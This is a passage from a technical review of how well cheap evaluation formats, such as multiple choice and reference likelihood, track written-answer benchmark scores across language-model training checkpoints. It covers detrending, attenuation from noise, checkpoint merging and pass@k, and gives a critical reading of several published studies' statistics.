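This method uses all the checkpoints and does not double the noise variance, but the result depends on which curve we fit as the trend. If we fit straight lines against the token count instead of its logarithm, the correlation between the deviations is 0.81. Straight lines miss the bend in both formats' scores, so the bend stays in the deviations and raises their correlation. A very flexible curve can instead remove real rises and falls that the two formats share. Researchers who report a correlation after removing the trend should say which curve they fitted and check whether another reasonable curve gives a similar result.

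Developers can also compare the correlation with one they have reason to think comes mostly from the shared trend. Suppose the multiple-choice version of a mathematics benchmark correlates at 0.96 with the written version and at 0.94 with a test of French history. The 0.96 correlation is then weak evidence that the multiple-choice version tracks mathematical ability in particular. This comparison needs no assumption about the shape of the trend. But no two benchmarks are completely unrelated, because a model that gets better at predicting text usually improves at many tasks at once.

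Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks across released models and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Two formats of the same benchmark should correlate considerably more strongly across models than these pairs do before anyone substitutes one for the other.

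Epoch AI points out that these figures depend on the range of models. One of the tests, METR's Time Horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and nearly any benchmark would rank those models in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for rankings to differ. Similarly, including the first few checkpoints of a training run, when the model can do almost nothing, raises the correlation without making the cheap format more useful later in the run. Researchers can avoid this by also calculating the correlation over the later checkpoints alone, although noise then becomes a bigger problem.

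### How noise weakens a correlation

Charles Spearman, after whom the rank correlation is named, worked out in 1904 how measurement error affects a correlation. The formula uses the reliability of each measurement, which is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from true differences:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of cheap × reliability of expensive).

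Suppose the true correlation between two formats is 0.95, and the reliability is 0.8 for the cheap format and 0.5 for the expensive one. Noise will lower the observed correlation to about 0.95 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.60, an effect called attenuation. A developer might reject the cheap format because of this low correlation, although most of the shortfall comes from noise in the expensive format.

Reliability depends on the checkpoints as well as on the benchmark. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point and the true scores over a whole run have a standard deviation of 10 points, reliability is 100 / 101, or 0.99. Over the last few checkpoints, the true scores may have a standard deviation of only half a point, which lowers reliability to 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.20. If both formats have this reliability, their measured scores correlate at only 0.20 even when their true scores correlate perfectly.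 Two formats can therefore correlate almost perfectly over the full run and hardly at all near its end, even though the agreement between their true scores hasn't changed.

Researchers can reverse the formula by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In the example, 0.60 / 0.63 gives back 0.95. But the correction depends on accurate reliability estimates. If the researchers had estimated the reliability of the expensive format at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the corrected correlation would be 1.23, which is impossible.

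The formula also assumes that the noise in one format is independent of the noise in the other. This may not hold for checkpoints, because both formats test the same weights. If the last few batches of training data temporarily make the model worse, its scores may drop in both formats. This shared noise can raise the correlation instead of lowering it.

### What a handful of checkpoints can show

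Even without bias, a correlation from a few checkpoints is very uncertain. The usual confidence interval is based on z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent points. For r = 0.87 and eight points, z is 1.33 and the standard error is 0.45. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.46 to 2.21, or about 0.43 to 0.98 for r, so the two formats could agree almost perfectly or only weakly. With 30 independent points, the interval for r would still be 0.74 to 0.94. With four, as in the first example with r = 0.87, it would run from −0.56 to almost 1.

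Neighbouring checkpoints are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Granger and Newbold give a formula for the variance of the correlation between two unrelated series of T values in which each value carries over a share φ of the previous one:

variance ≈ (1/T) × (1 + φ²) / (1 − φ²).

For 20 values and φ = 0.9, the variance is about 0.47, compared with 0.05 for independent values. By this measure, 20 such checkpoints provide about as much information as two independent ones. Saving checkpoints more often makes the problem worse because consecutive checkpoints are then more similar.

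Resampling the checkpoints at random, a common way to estimate uncertainty, does not solve this problem. Xie and Zhu show that tests based on such resampling also indicate relationships between independent random walks. Additional training runs are more informative than additional checkpoints because each run gives a separate within-model correlation, and the spread of these correlations better indicates how much the result might change with the next model.

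### Measuring signal and noise

To judge which benchmarks are precise enough for development decisions, Heineman and colleagues compare the differences between models with the variation between checkpoints. They define noise as the standard deviation of a model's last n checkpoint scores, divided by the average of those scores. Signal is the largest difference between the final scores of any two models trained with similar compute, divided by the average over all the models. The signal-to-noise ratio is

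[max |mⱼ − mₖ| / average over models] / [standard deviation of last n checkpoints / their average].

If the models' final scores range from 40 to 60 with an average of 50, the signal is 20/50, or 0.4. If the last checkpoints of one run average 50 with a standard deviation of 1, the noise is 1/50, or 0.02, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20. Dividing by the averages makes benchmarks with different scales comparable.

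The variation between checkpoints can be as large as the improvements that developers hope to detect. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a billion-parameter model, scores on ARC Challenge, a set of hard science questions, spanned 1.7 percentage points. Heineman and colleagues also trained ten models with different initial weights and ten with the data in different orders. Benchmarks that varied more between checkpoints also varied more between these runs, with R² values of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. Developers can therefore use the checkpoints from a single run to estimate roughly how sensitive a benchmark is to the random seed.

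The main test used the 25 pretraining recipes from *DataDecide*. For each benchmark, Heineman and colleagues calculated the signal-to-noise ratio of small models, with 60 to 750 million parameters, and their decision accuracy, meaning how accurately they predicted the ranking of the billion-parameter models. The ratio had a correlation of 0.791 with decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. A benchmark can rank recipes reliably only if the differences between their scores are large relative to the noise.

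The 0.791 may be slightly too high, because the researchers tried about 20 definitions of signal and chose the one that best predicted decision accuracy. Several others did almost as well, so the general result does not depend on this choice. But the chosen definition uses only the best and worst models, so a single very poor model can raise the signal without making the others easier to tell apart.

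The ratio changes with model size, and how it changes depends on the format. The ratios below compare OLMo 2 models with other open models trained with similar amounts of compute.

| Benchmark | Format | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | multiple choice | 39.8 | 23.9 | 8.2 |
| SocialIQA | multiple choice | 8.7 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Minerva MATH | written | 2.3 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| MBPP | code | 0.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 |

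For the smallest model, the standard deviation of the MBPP score between checkpoints was a quarter of the score. A weak correlation between a cheap coding test and MBPP at this size could therefore come from noise in MBPP rather than a flaw in the cheap test. By 32 billion parameters, the models score so similarly on the two multiple-choice benchmarks that these benchmarks have lost most of their signal, and the cheap format may now be the less reliable one.

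Adding questions does not necessarily reduce checkpoint noise. AutoBencher, a benchmark of about 30,000 questions written by a language model, was noisier than a 300-question sample of ARC-Easy. Conversely, Heineman and colleagues improved decision accuracy on MMLU by 2.6 percentage points by keeping only the 16 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios. They suspect that the noisy subjects contain more faulty questions, since ten of the 20 subjects with many labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This overlap is only limited evidence, because about seven of MMLU's 57 subjects would be in both groups by chance.

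Estimating the noise accurately takes many checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues treated the standard deviation of 30 checkpoints as the true value and drew smaller samples from them. For ARC Challenge, five checkpoints gave an estimate within 20% of this value only 44% of the time, while 20 checkpoints did so 98% of the time. The 98% figure is too high because each sample of 20 contained two-thirds of the scores it was compared with. For 20 independent, normally distributed scores, the figure would be about 78%.

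### Averaging the scores of several checkpoints

If the noise at different checkpoints is independent, averaging k scores divides the noise variance by k. In the attenuation example, the expensive format had a reliability of 0.5, so its true variance and noise variance were equal. Averaging its scores over four neighbouring checkpoints would cut the noise variance to a quarter and raise the reliability to 0.8, if the true score hardly changes across those checkpoints. The observed correlation would then rise from 0.60 to 0.76, with no change to the cheap format.

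Results from a single checkpoint can be misleading, as *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba et al., 2026) shows. The experiment tested whether language models learn better if they first train briefly on artificial sequences of brackets. It compared models with and without this warm-up for 12 combinations of model size and training data. One of the tests was BLiMP, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair.

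For one model with 500 million parameters, the warm-up appeared to improve the BLiMP score by 2.93 points at the final checkpoint. Averaged over six checkpoints from the second half of training, the effect was −0.28 points, and the model with the warm-up was ahead at only two of the six. The sign of the effect changed in this way for six of the 12 combinations. When Yamaguchi and colleagues used the average of ten other benchmarks instead of BLiMP, the sign never changed. Averaging over benchmarks, like averaging over checkpoints, cancels some of the noise.

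Noise may not account for the whole difference. The training software lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, during the last 10% of the run. Only the final checkpoint of the six had completed this stage, so some of its gain could be lasting. The effect averaged −0.28 points with a standard deviation of 2.02 points over the six checkpoints, so the data are compatible with no effect. BLiMP requires no written answers, so the example also shows that cheap formats can be noisy.

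The gains from averaging are smaller in the experiments of Heineman and colleagues. When they ranked recipes by the average score on 30 benchmarks, averaging scores over the last few checkpoints instead of using only the final one raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3%. They write that averaging improved all but two tasks, but in their main table decision accuracy improves on only ten of the 20 individual benchmarks, stays the same on five and gets slightly worse on five. The scores in this comparison were bits-per-byte, which already vary less between checkpoints than accuracy does, so averaging had less noise to remove.

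Averaging can also bring back the problem of shared trends. If a developer replaces each score with the average of the last five, neighbouring averages share four of their five scores. The curves for both formats become smoother and the correlation between them usually rises, but the number of independent observations does not. Averaging over separate blocks of checkpoints avoids this overlap. An average over recent checkpoints also lags behind the model's current performance and may hide a sudden drop that the developer needs to see.

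### Merging checkpoints and sampling more answers

Averaging scores takes a lot of compute for written answers, because the developer has to run the full test on every checkpoint. Merging takes less, because the developer averages the weights of several recent checkpoints and tests the resulting model once. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) combines merging with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Merging is meant to reduce the variation between checkpoints, and pass@k is meant to reduce the variation from sampling different answers from the same checkpoint.

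For N checkpoints with weights θ, the merged model is

θ̂ = (θ_T + θ_{T−1} + … + θ_{T−N+1}) / N.

Training continues from the latest unmerged checkpoint, so merging affects only the evaluation. If each checkpoint's weights equal an ideal value plus independent noise, merging N checkpoints divides the noise variance by N. But a benchmark score is not a linear function of the weights, so the merged model's score is generally not the average of the original scores. Wang and colleagues note that merging approximates the effect of lowering the learning rate. The merged model's score therefore roughly indicates how well the model would do if training were coming to an end. This differs from the current checkpoint's score, though it may be more useful.

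They measured stability with Kendall's tau between the benchmark scores and the order of the checkpoints. A tau of 1 means every later checkpoint scores higher than every earlier one. The next table gives the average tau over two mathematics and two coding benchmarks for three models. The 4B and 8B models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token.

| Model | Single checkpoint, pass@1 | Merging 5 checkpoints | Pass@16 | Both |
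|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 4B | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 8B | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

One of these figures, the 1B model's average with pass@16, differs from the published one. Wang and colleagues give 0.562, but the four values in that row (0.800, 0.889, 0.366 and 0.783) average 0.71. The published average would mean that pass@16 made the smallest model's scores less stable, when on average it made them more stable. Using both methods is best on average for all three models, though not on every benchmark. On MATH, the 4B model had a tau of 0.81 with pass@16 alone and 0.62 with both methods.

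Merging more checkpoints helps only up to a point. In a test on 14 benchmarks with checkpoints 12.5 billion tokens apart, tau averaged 0.32 without merging, 0.49 with four checkpoints, 0.58 with eight and 0.51 with 12. For CMATH, a set of Chinese school mathematics problems, tau rose from 0.22 to 0.70 with four checkpoints and fell back to 0.25 with 12. Twelve checkpoints cover a long stretch of training, and the model changes over that stretch.

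Pass@k works only for written answers and code, because a model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 68% chance of being right at least once in four attempts. On the Chinese multiple-choice exam CMMLU, tau fell from 0.91 with greedy decoding to 0.30 with pass@4. Developers who compare a multiple-choice format with a written one may therefore need to reduce noise differently in each.

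Pass@16 may give a steadier curve because it measures a different ability, how many problems the model can solve at least occasionally, and this ability grows more steadily during training. This seems more plausible than Wang and colleagues' explanation that pass@16 is a less noisy measurement. They drew only 16 answers per problem, so the result for each problem is 1 if any answer is right and 0 otherwise. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, this result has a variance of about 0.25, compared with 0.05 for a single attempt and 0.003 for the average of all 16. Lower sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain why tau on GSM8K was 0.72 for pass@16 and 0.50 for pass@1, calculated from the same 16 answers.

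A more basic objection to tau as a measure of test quality is that it assumes the model's ability rises steadily. Suppose a model's true scores at successive checkpoints are 10, 20, 30, 28 and 24. A perfect test would follow the decline and have a tau of 0.4, while a useless test that returned the number of training tokens would have a tau of 1.

Such declines occur in practice. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) analysed 50 training runs, ten for each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy fell for every size except the largest, and most clearly for the smallest models. The pattern recurred with different seeds, so it is unlikely to be checkpoint noise. A method that smoothed the decline away would improve tau but mislead the developer.

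A high tau with training time also raises the correlation between formats, because they share the same trend. If two formats each have a tau of 1 with training time, their Kendall correlation with each other is also 1, whatever they measure. Researchers who merge checkpoints and then report closer agreement between the formats should therefore repeat the comparison after removing the trend.

A better test of a smoothing method is whether it predicts something outside the curve. Wang and colleagues do this in part by checking rankings after fine-tuning. Heineman and colleagues compared the rankings of partly trained models with their rankings at the end of training. Replacing each model's latest score with a weighted average that favours recent checkpoints made the early rankings more accurate at almost every point in training. This result depends only on which models finish ahead, so no model's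 score has to rise steadily.

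## Direct tests of cheap formats against expensive ones

Testing finished models in both a cheap and an expensive format is the easiest comparison, but it only shows how well the scores correlate across models. Hangya and colleagues also tested checkpoints, which provides the most direct evidence on whether the formats agree during training. Within a run, multiple-choice scores usually rose along with scores for written answers. But the correlations in their main table seem to cover only five of the eight models they describe, and much of the agreement may come from scores generally rising during training.

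### Evidence from finished models

In *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) converted GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark with written answers, into GSM-MC, a multiple-choice version answered by option label. They ran 60 open models on the written version and used the models' wrong answers as distractors. Scores on the two versions correlated strongly across models, whether each question had two options or eight.

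Zhang and colleagues tested how much the wrong answers matter by building ten four-option versions with different wrong answers and option orders. The correlation with the written scores averaged 0.859. In ten further versions, the wrong answers were random numbers, usually between half and one and a half times the right answer, and the average correlation fell to 0.705.

These correlations are across finished models, and checkpoints from a single training run could behave quite differently. Several of the models scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Llama 2 13B got 31.5%, so its earlier checkpoints would have had little room to show progress. On 1,000 questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over four letters, Pythia 6.9B always gave B or C the highest probability. Changing the distractors and option order also moved a model's score by about one point (the standard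 deviation across the ten versions). That is small compared with the differences between models, whose scores ranged from 25% to 61%, but as large as many gains between neighbouring checkpoints. A developer who used the same version throughout a run would avoid part of this variation.

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to replace more expensive tests, in which the model works as an agent through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. One of their four targets was SWE-Bench Verified, in which the model has to fix real bugs in software projects. The cheap candidates were about 59,700 questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks. For each target, the method selects 100 of these questions and fits a weighted sum of their scores to the agent scores. It selects all 100 because they rank the models in a similar order to the target, and some also because they capture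 much of the variation between models.

Song and colleagues tested the method on 14 models, predicting each model's score with questions and weights chosen using only the other 13.

| Target | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

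SWE-Bench Verified has the smallest error but also the weakest rank correlation. The models' scores on it were probably close together, in which case even guessing the average for every model would have given a small error.

Song and colleagues suggest using the method to monitor training checkpoints, but they tested only finished models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The questions it selected may not suit this use. SWE-Bench Verified involves only text and code, yet 65 of its 100 substitute questions test image understanding and only seven test code generation. Song and colleagues explain that most of the 14 models already write code well, so image questions separate them better. This can work as long as the models that are better at coding are also better at image questions. But further training on code may raise a model's SWE-Bench score without changing its ability to solve visual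 puzzles. They also warn that errors may grow for models unlike the 14 used to build the test, and a half-trained checkpoint is such a model.

### Eight models and 55 checkpoints

Hangya and colleagues chose open base models whose developers had published intermediate checkpoints.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Checkpoints tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (three models) | 1B, 2.8B, 6.9B | 0.3 trillion each | 5 each |
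| OLMo 1B | 1B | 3.05 trillion | 9 |
| OLMo 7B | 7B | 2.75 trillion | 8 |
| Amber | 7B | 1.25 trillion | 7 |
| Crystal | 7B | 1.4 trillion | 7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7B | 4 trillion | 9 |

They took checkpoints at roughly 20, 40, 60, 100 and 300 billion tokens, and then at 1, 1.3, 2, 3 and 4 trillion for the models that trained that long. The last OLMo 2 checkpoint comes from midtraining, and Crystal's checkpoints come from three phases of training, so some of the changes between checkpoints may reflect a different mix of training data as well as more of it.

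The four written benchmarks were GSM8K for mathematics, TriviaQA for factual knowledge, SQuAD for reading comprehension, and a version of the coding test HumanEval in six programming languages. Each GSM8K prompt included five worked examples, and the prompts for the other benchmarks included none. The multiple-choice versions used the completion format with length normalisation. For reference likelihood, Hangya and colleagues added up the log probabilities of the correct answers over the whole benchmark.

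Most of these benchmarks come without wrong options, so the researchers made two kinds of distractor. Random distractors are the answers to other questions in the benchmark, and plausible distractors are wrong answers written by the language model Llama 3.1 70B. For example, one TriviaQA question asks which European country was the first to abolish capital punishment, and the reference answer is Norway. The random distractors are "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6", which a model can reject without knowing the answer. The plausible distractors are Germany, Italy and Poland.

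For GSM8K, each option is a full worked solution. One problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. The correct solution ends with 12 × 52 = 624, and one distractor ends with 12 × 50 = 600. HumanEval's plausible distractor is a faulty program that comes with the dataset, so each problem has two options instead of four. SQuAD has only random distractors, but they are less obviously wrong because they come from the same passage as the correct answer.

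The next table shows how strongly each cheap format correlates with written answers. The across-model figures are rank correlations, and the HumanEval figures are averages over the six programming languages.

| Benchmark | Cheap format | Average within-model | Pooled | Across-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | plausible distractors | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| GSM8K | random distractors | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
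| GSM8K | reference likelihood | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| TriviaQA | plausible distractors | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| TriviaQA | random distractors | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| TriviaQA | reference likelihood | −0.58 | −0.17 | −0.90 |
| SQuAD | random distractors | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| SQuAD | reference likelihood | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| HumanEval | plausible distractors | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| HumanEval | random distractors | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
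| HumanEval | reference likelihood | −0.19 | −0.03 | −0.43 |

Multiple-choice scores correlate with written-answer scores at 0.71 to 0.87 within models, while reference likelihood correlates much more weakly, except on GSM8K. Hangya and colleagues conclude that multiple choice can be used to monitor a run and to compare models, but they advise against dropping written tests altogether.

The HumanEval averages don't show how much the results differ between programming languages. With plausible distractors, the within-model correlation is between 0.79 and 0.93 in every language, but the across-model correlation is 0.90 in C++, Java and JavaScript and only 0.20 in Python. With random distractors in Rust, the within-model correlation is 0.82 and the across-model correlation is −0.30. For coding, the evidence that multiple choice tracks a model's progress during training is more consistent than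 the evidence that it ranks models correctly.

The two kinds of distractor perform almost equally well here, whereas model-made distractors were clearly better in GSM-MC. The experiments also differed in design. Zhang and colleagues used answer labels and random numbers, while Hangya and colleagues used full solutions and took their random distractors from other problems. The GSM-MC comparison also covers many more models, so it can better detect a difference in how well the formats rank them.

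Hangya and colleagues found a difference by model size. For the models with 1 to 2.8 billion parameters, random distractors gave higher correlations than plausible ones, by 0.06 within models and 0.52 across them. For the larger models, plausible distractors gave higher correlations, by 0.02 and 0.07. The researchers suspect that weak models give answers unrelated to the question, while stronger ones make small mistakes that only a plausible distractor can expose. But only three of the models are small, and without ties a rank correlation across three models can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. The gap of 0.52 is weak evidence for this reason, even though it is an average over several benchmarks.

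### Where the measures disagree

Hangya and colleagues also tried scoring only the final number in GSM8K, giving SQuAD questions more wrong answer choices, and replacing two of the converted benchmarks with existing multiple-choice tests.

| Written benchmark | Cheap test | Average within-model | Pooled | Across-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | multiple choice, final number only | 0.48 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
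| GSM8K | likelihood, final number only | 0.13 | −0.08 | 0.50 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| SQuAD | multiple choice, more distractors | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| SQuAD | BoolQ | 0.79 | 0.09 | −0.30 |

Multiple choice with only the final number ranks the models perfectly on GSM8K, but its average within-model correlation is just 0.48. This may be because the weaker models could hardly solve these problems in either format. Their scores would then vary mostly because of noise, which would pull their within-model correlations towards zero, but the ranking would still separate weak models from strong ones. A few high scores from the strongest models could also account for the pooled correlation of 0.90. If this is right, the format might work well for monitoring a strong model. Hangya and colleagues do not publish the per-model correlations needed to check this.

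They favour the final-number version in one respect, because its average curve over all models shows the same late jump as the written scores. With full solutions, scores rise early and then slow down. But the Pythia runs stop at 300 billion tokens, so the later part of the average curve includes only the other models. Some of the late jump may occur because weaker models have dropped out.

BoolQ shows the opposite pattern, in which the formats agree well within models but not across them. Its pooled correlation is close to zero, so reporting only this figure would have hidden both relationships.

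On TriviaQA, reference likelihood correlates negatively with written-answer scores, at −0.58 within models and −0.90 across them. The models gave the reference answers less and less probability during training even as their written answers improved. Reversing the sign of the likelihood score would not fix this, because the direction of the correlation depends on the benchmark. On HumanEval in Python, the correlations are 0.78 within models and 1.00 across them, but in the other five programming languages both are negative.

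### How many models the rankings cover

Hangya and colleagues print a p-value beside each correlation, which makes it possible to check how many models went into it. The usual test for a rank correlation ρ between n models calculates

t = ρ × √[(n − 2) / (1 − ρ²)].

The reported p-values for single benchmarks match a sample of five models. For ρ = 0.90, the reported p-value is 0.04. With five models, t is 3.58 and p is 0.037, which rounds to 0.04. With eight models, t would be 5.06 and p would be about 0.002. Other reported values that match five models include p = 0.10 for a correlation of 0.80 and p = 0.62 for −0.30.

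The correlations also suggest that there were five models. With five models and no tied scores, a rank correlation is always a multiple of 0.1, and so is every across-model correlation reported for a single benchmark or programming language. Eight models without ties could produce 0.79 or 0.81, but not 0.80, which appears several times.

The p-values printed with the pooled correlations allow a similar check of how many checkpoints were included. For reference likelihood on SQuAD, the pooled correlation is 0.38 with a p-value of 0.02, which is consistent with 40 checkpoints. With all 55, the p-value would be about 0.004. Allowing for rounding, the printed values together are consistent with 40 to 42 checkpoints. Leaving out the three Pythia models gives 40, while leaving out any other three models would give 38 or fewer.

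Hangya and colleagues describe their main correlations as covering eight models, and the arithmetic suggests that the Pythia models are not among them. The researchers certainly tested the Pythia models, which appear in the running times and must also be part of the comparison by model size.

The across-model results are less certain than the printed p-values suggest, because the formula for t is an approximation that works poorly with only five models. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways. Five of those rankings correlate with a given ranking at 0.90 or higher, and another five at −0.90 or lower. The exact two-sided p-value for a correlation of 0.90 is therefore 10/120, or 0.083, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Even a perfect correlation, for which the printed p-value is 0.00, has an exact p-value of 2/120, or 0.017.

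A rank correlation of 0.90 across five models means that the cheap format put nine of the ten pairs in the right order. This is a good result, but swapping one more pair of neighbours can lower the coefficient to 0.80. The study's five models are too few to show that a multiple-choice version with a correlation of 1.00 ranks models better than one with 0.90.

### Training length and shared trends

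The across-model rankings may also partly reflect training length. OLMo 2's average score includes checkpoints up to 4 trillion tokens, while Amber's includes none past 1.25 trillion. The five models that seem to remain all have a checkpoint between 1.25 and 1.4 trillion tokens, so Hangya and colleagues could have compared them at nearly the same point in training.

On GSM8K with plausible distractors, the pooled correlation is 0.51, compared with an average of 0.71 within models. Hangya and colleagues attribute such gaps to slight differences between models in the scaling between the two formats, but a gap this large suggests the differences are more than slight. Differences in the models' starting levels, as in the example of models A, B and C, could also lower the pooled correlation. On TriviaQA with plausible distractors, differences between models instead raise the pooled correlation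 above the average within models.

Hangya and colleagues report within-model correlations only for raw scores, not for changes from one checkpoint to the next or for scores with the trend removed. For monitoring, this is the largest gap in the analysis. The checkpoints range from 20 billion to as many as 4 trillion tokens, and most scores rise considerably over that range, so the shared trend could account for much of the agreement.

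Their tests with MMLU and BoolQ give a rough idea of how much agreement to expect from the trend alone. Within models, the multiple-choice versions of TriviaQA have average correlations of 0.87 and 0.86 with the written version, while MMLU, a different benchmark, has 0.85. For SQuAD, the converted version has an average correlation of 0.87 with the written version, and BoolQ has 0.79. Converting the original questions therefore raised the average correlation by only 0.01 to 0.08 compared with using a different benchmark.

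This small advantage has two possible interpretations. MMLU may track the ability that TriviaQA measures, since both test factual knowledge. Alternatively, almost any benchmark that improves during training might correlate with TriviaQA at about 0.85. Comparing written TriviaQA answers with the multiple-choice version of HumanEval would help decide between these interpretations, and the existing scores are enough for that comparison.

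A summary from Fraunhofer IIS describes the cheap tests as closely mirroring both improvements and setbacks. This goes further than the published results, because the correlations do not test setbacks separately. If scores rise at most checkpoints, the correlation can be high even when the cheap format misses the few declines. Those declines matter most to a developer who wants early warning of a failing run. A simple test would be to count how often the cheap score fell when the written score fell by more than its usual noise.

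### Predicting the next written score

Hangya and colleagues also tried to predict written scores directly. For each checkpoint, they fitted a straight line to the cheap and written scores of the previous three checkpoints, then used it to predict the current checkpoint's written score from its cheap score.

Suppose three checkpoints score 40, 44 and 46 in the cheap format and 10, 12 and 14 in the written format. A line fitted to these scores rises by 0.64 written points for every cheap point, so if the next checkpoint scores 50 in the cheap format, the predicted written score is 16.3. Continuing the rise from 10 to 12 to 14, without using the cheap scores, gives a prediction of 16. The cheap format is useful here only if its predictions are better than this simpler method's.

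| Benchmark | Cheap format | Average error (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | plausible distractors | 3.1 | 0.48 |
| GSM8K | random distractors | 3.8 | 0.43 |
| TriviaQA | plausible distractors | 5.4 | 0.98 |
| TriviaQA | random distractors | 4.7 | 1.00 |
| TriviaQA | reference likelihood | 7.1 | 0.98 |
| SQuAD | random distractors | 4.6 | 0.93 |
| HumanEval | plausible distractors | 2.5 | 0.87 |
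| HumanEval | random distractors | 3.0 | 0.79 |

The rank correlation compares the order of the models by predicted score with their order by true score. The errors for multiple choice look small, but Hangya and colleagues give no baseline that omits the cheap score, such as the error from continuing the recent trend or from assuming that the written score had not changed since the last checkpoint. We therefore cannot tell how much the cheap format contributed.

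The TriviaQA results suggest that the regression's predictions relied mostly on the earlier written scores. Reference likelihood alone ranked the models almost backwards, at −0.90, but in the regression it reached 0.98, the same as multiple choice with plausible distractors. A negative slope can partly correct for a reversed score, but the earlier written scores already separate strong models from weak ones, whichever format is added to them.

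A line fitted to three points can also give very inaccurate predictions. If the cheap scores are 50.0, 50.1 and 50.2 while the written scores are again 10, 12 and 14, the fitted slope is 20. When the next cheap score is 51, the predicted written score is 30, even though the earlier written scores rose by only 2 points at a time. This may be why likelihood, which the table mostly omits, had average errors of 66 points on SQuAD, 192 on HumanEval and a number too large to print on GSM8K. Limiting predictions to between 0% and 100% would have helped, because no error could then exceed 100 points.

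The experiment does not test whether the regression would let developers run written tests less often, which is the use Hangya and colleagues propose for it. Every prediction uses the true written scores of the three preceding checkpoints, so a developer making predictions this way throughout a run would have to run the written test at every checkpoint. The study's checkpoints are far apart, so the developer could in principle use the fitted line for checkpoints between them, but the study includes none of these.

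A test of infrequent monitoring would fit the line on every fifth checkpoint, for example, and predict the four in between without using their written scores. It would also need more data, because a model with five checkpoints allows only two predictions after the first three. The eight runs allow at most 31 predictions in total for each benchmark and format.

### Larger models and other checkpoint studies

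None of the eight models has more than 7 billion parameters. Hangya and colleagues suggest that larger models may behave differently and that likelihood, the cheapest format, might work better for them. Other studies of checkpoints provide only indirect evidence because they don't measure agreement between formats.

Luan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *BOSE*, tested 96 checkpoints of models with 1 and 2 billion parameters. They measured how steadily scores rose during training, again using the Kendall correlation between score and training order. Switching MMLU from the label format to the completion format raised this correlation from 0.64 to 0.85 for the smaller model. On CMMLU, the Chinese multiple-choice exam, the switch raised the smaller model's correlation but lowered the larger one's from 0.94 to 0.89.

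The written benchmarks rose less steadily, which limits how well a cheap format that rises steadily can agree with them. If two tests have Kendall correlations a and b with training order, and there are no ties, their correlation with each other lies between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. For the smaller model, the correlation with training order was 0.85 for MMLU by completion and 0.09 for written answers on Minerva MATH. If both tests covered the same checkpoints, their correlation with each other could be at most 0.24. CMATH, the easier Chinese mathematics benchmark, had a correlation of 0.67 with training order, so its correlation with MMLU could be between 0.51 and 0.82.

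Changing the prompt can also make the written score more or less steady. Luan and colleagues gave the models worked examples and a short, simple instruction. For the smaller model, this raised the Kendall correlation between the written score and training order from 0.42 to 0.67 on CMATH, but lowered it from 0.26 to 0.09 on Minerva MATH. So agreement between a cheap format and an expensive one can depend on how developers prompt for written answers, even if the cheap format stays the same.

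*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) examines language models, including one with 32 billion parameters, whose checkpoints switch back and forth between ways of handling a task, for example by falling back on memorised patterns. It compares this switching across datasets such as SST-2, a set of short film reviews, and IMDB, a set of longer ones. The correlations between datasets were usually low, although they were higher for larger models. Merging five consecutive checkpoints of the 32B model did not remove the switching. These tests deliberately put memorised patterns in conflict with the task, so ordinary benchmarks may agree better. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that developers can safely replace one benchmark with another on a similar subject, even if MMLU did track TriviaQA in smaller models.

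Some developers already collect much of the data that a larger study would need. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes scoring models on GSM8K, HumanEval and MBPP both by the likelihood they give the reference answer and by the answers they write, and it lists benchmark scores at successive checkpoints. If developers published both scores for every checkpoint, other researchers could calculate the correlation between them within each run, before and after removing the trend, without training or testing new models.

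## Why one format can improve while another stands still

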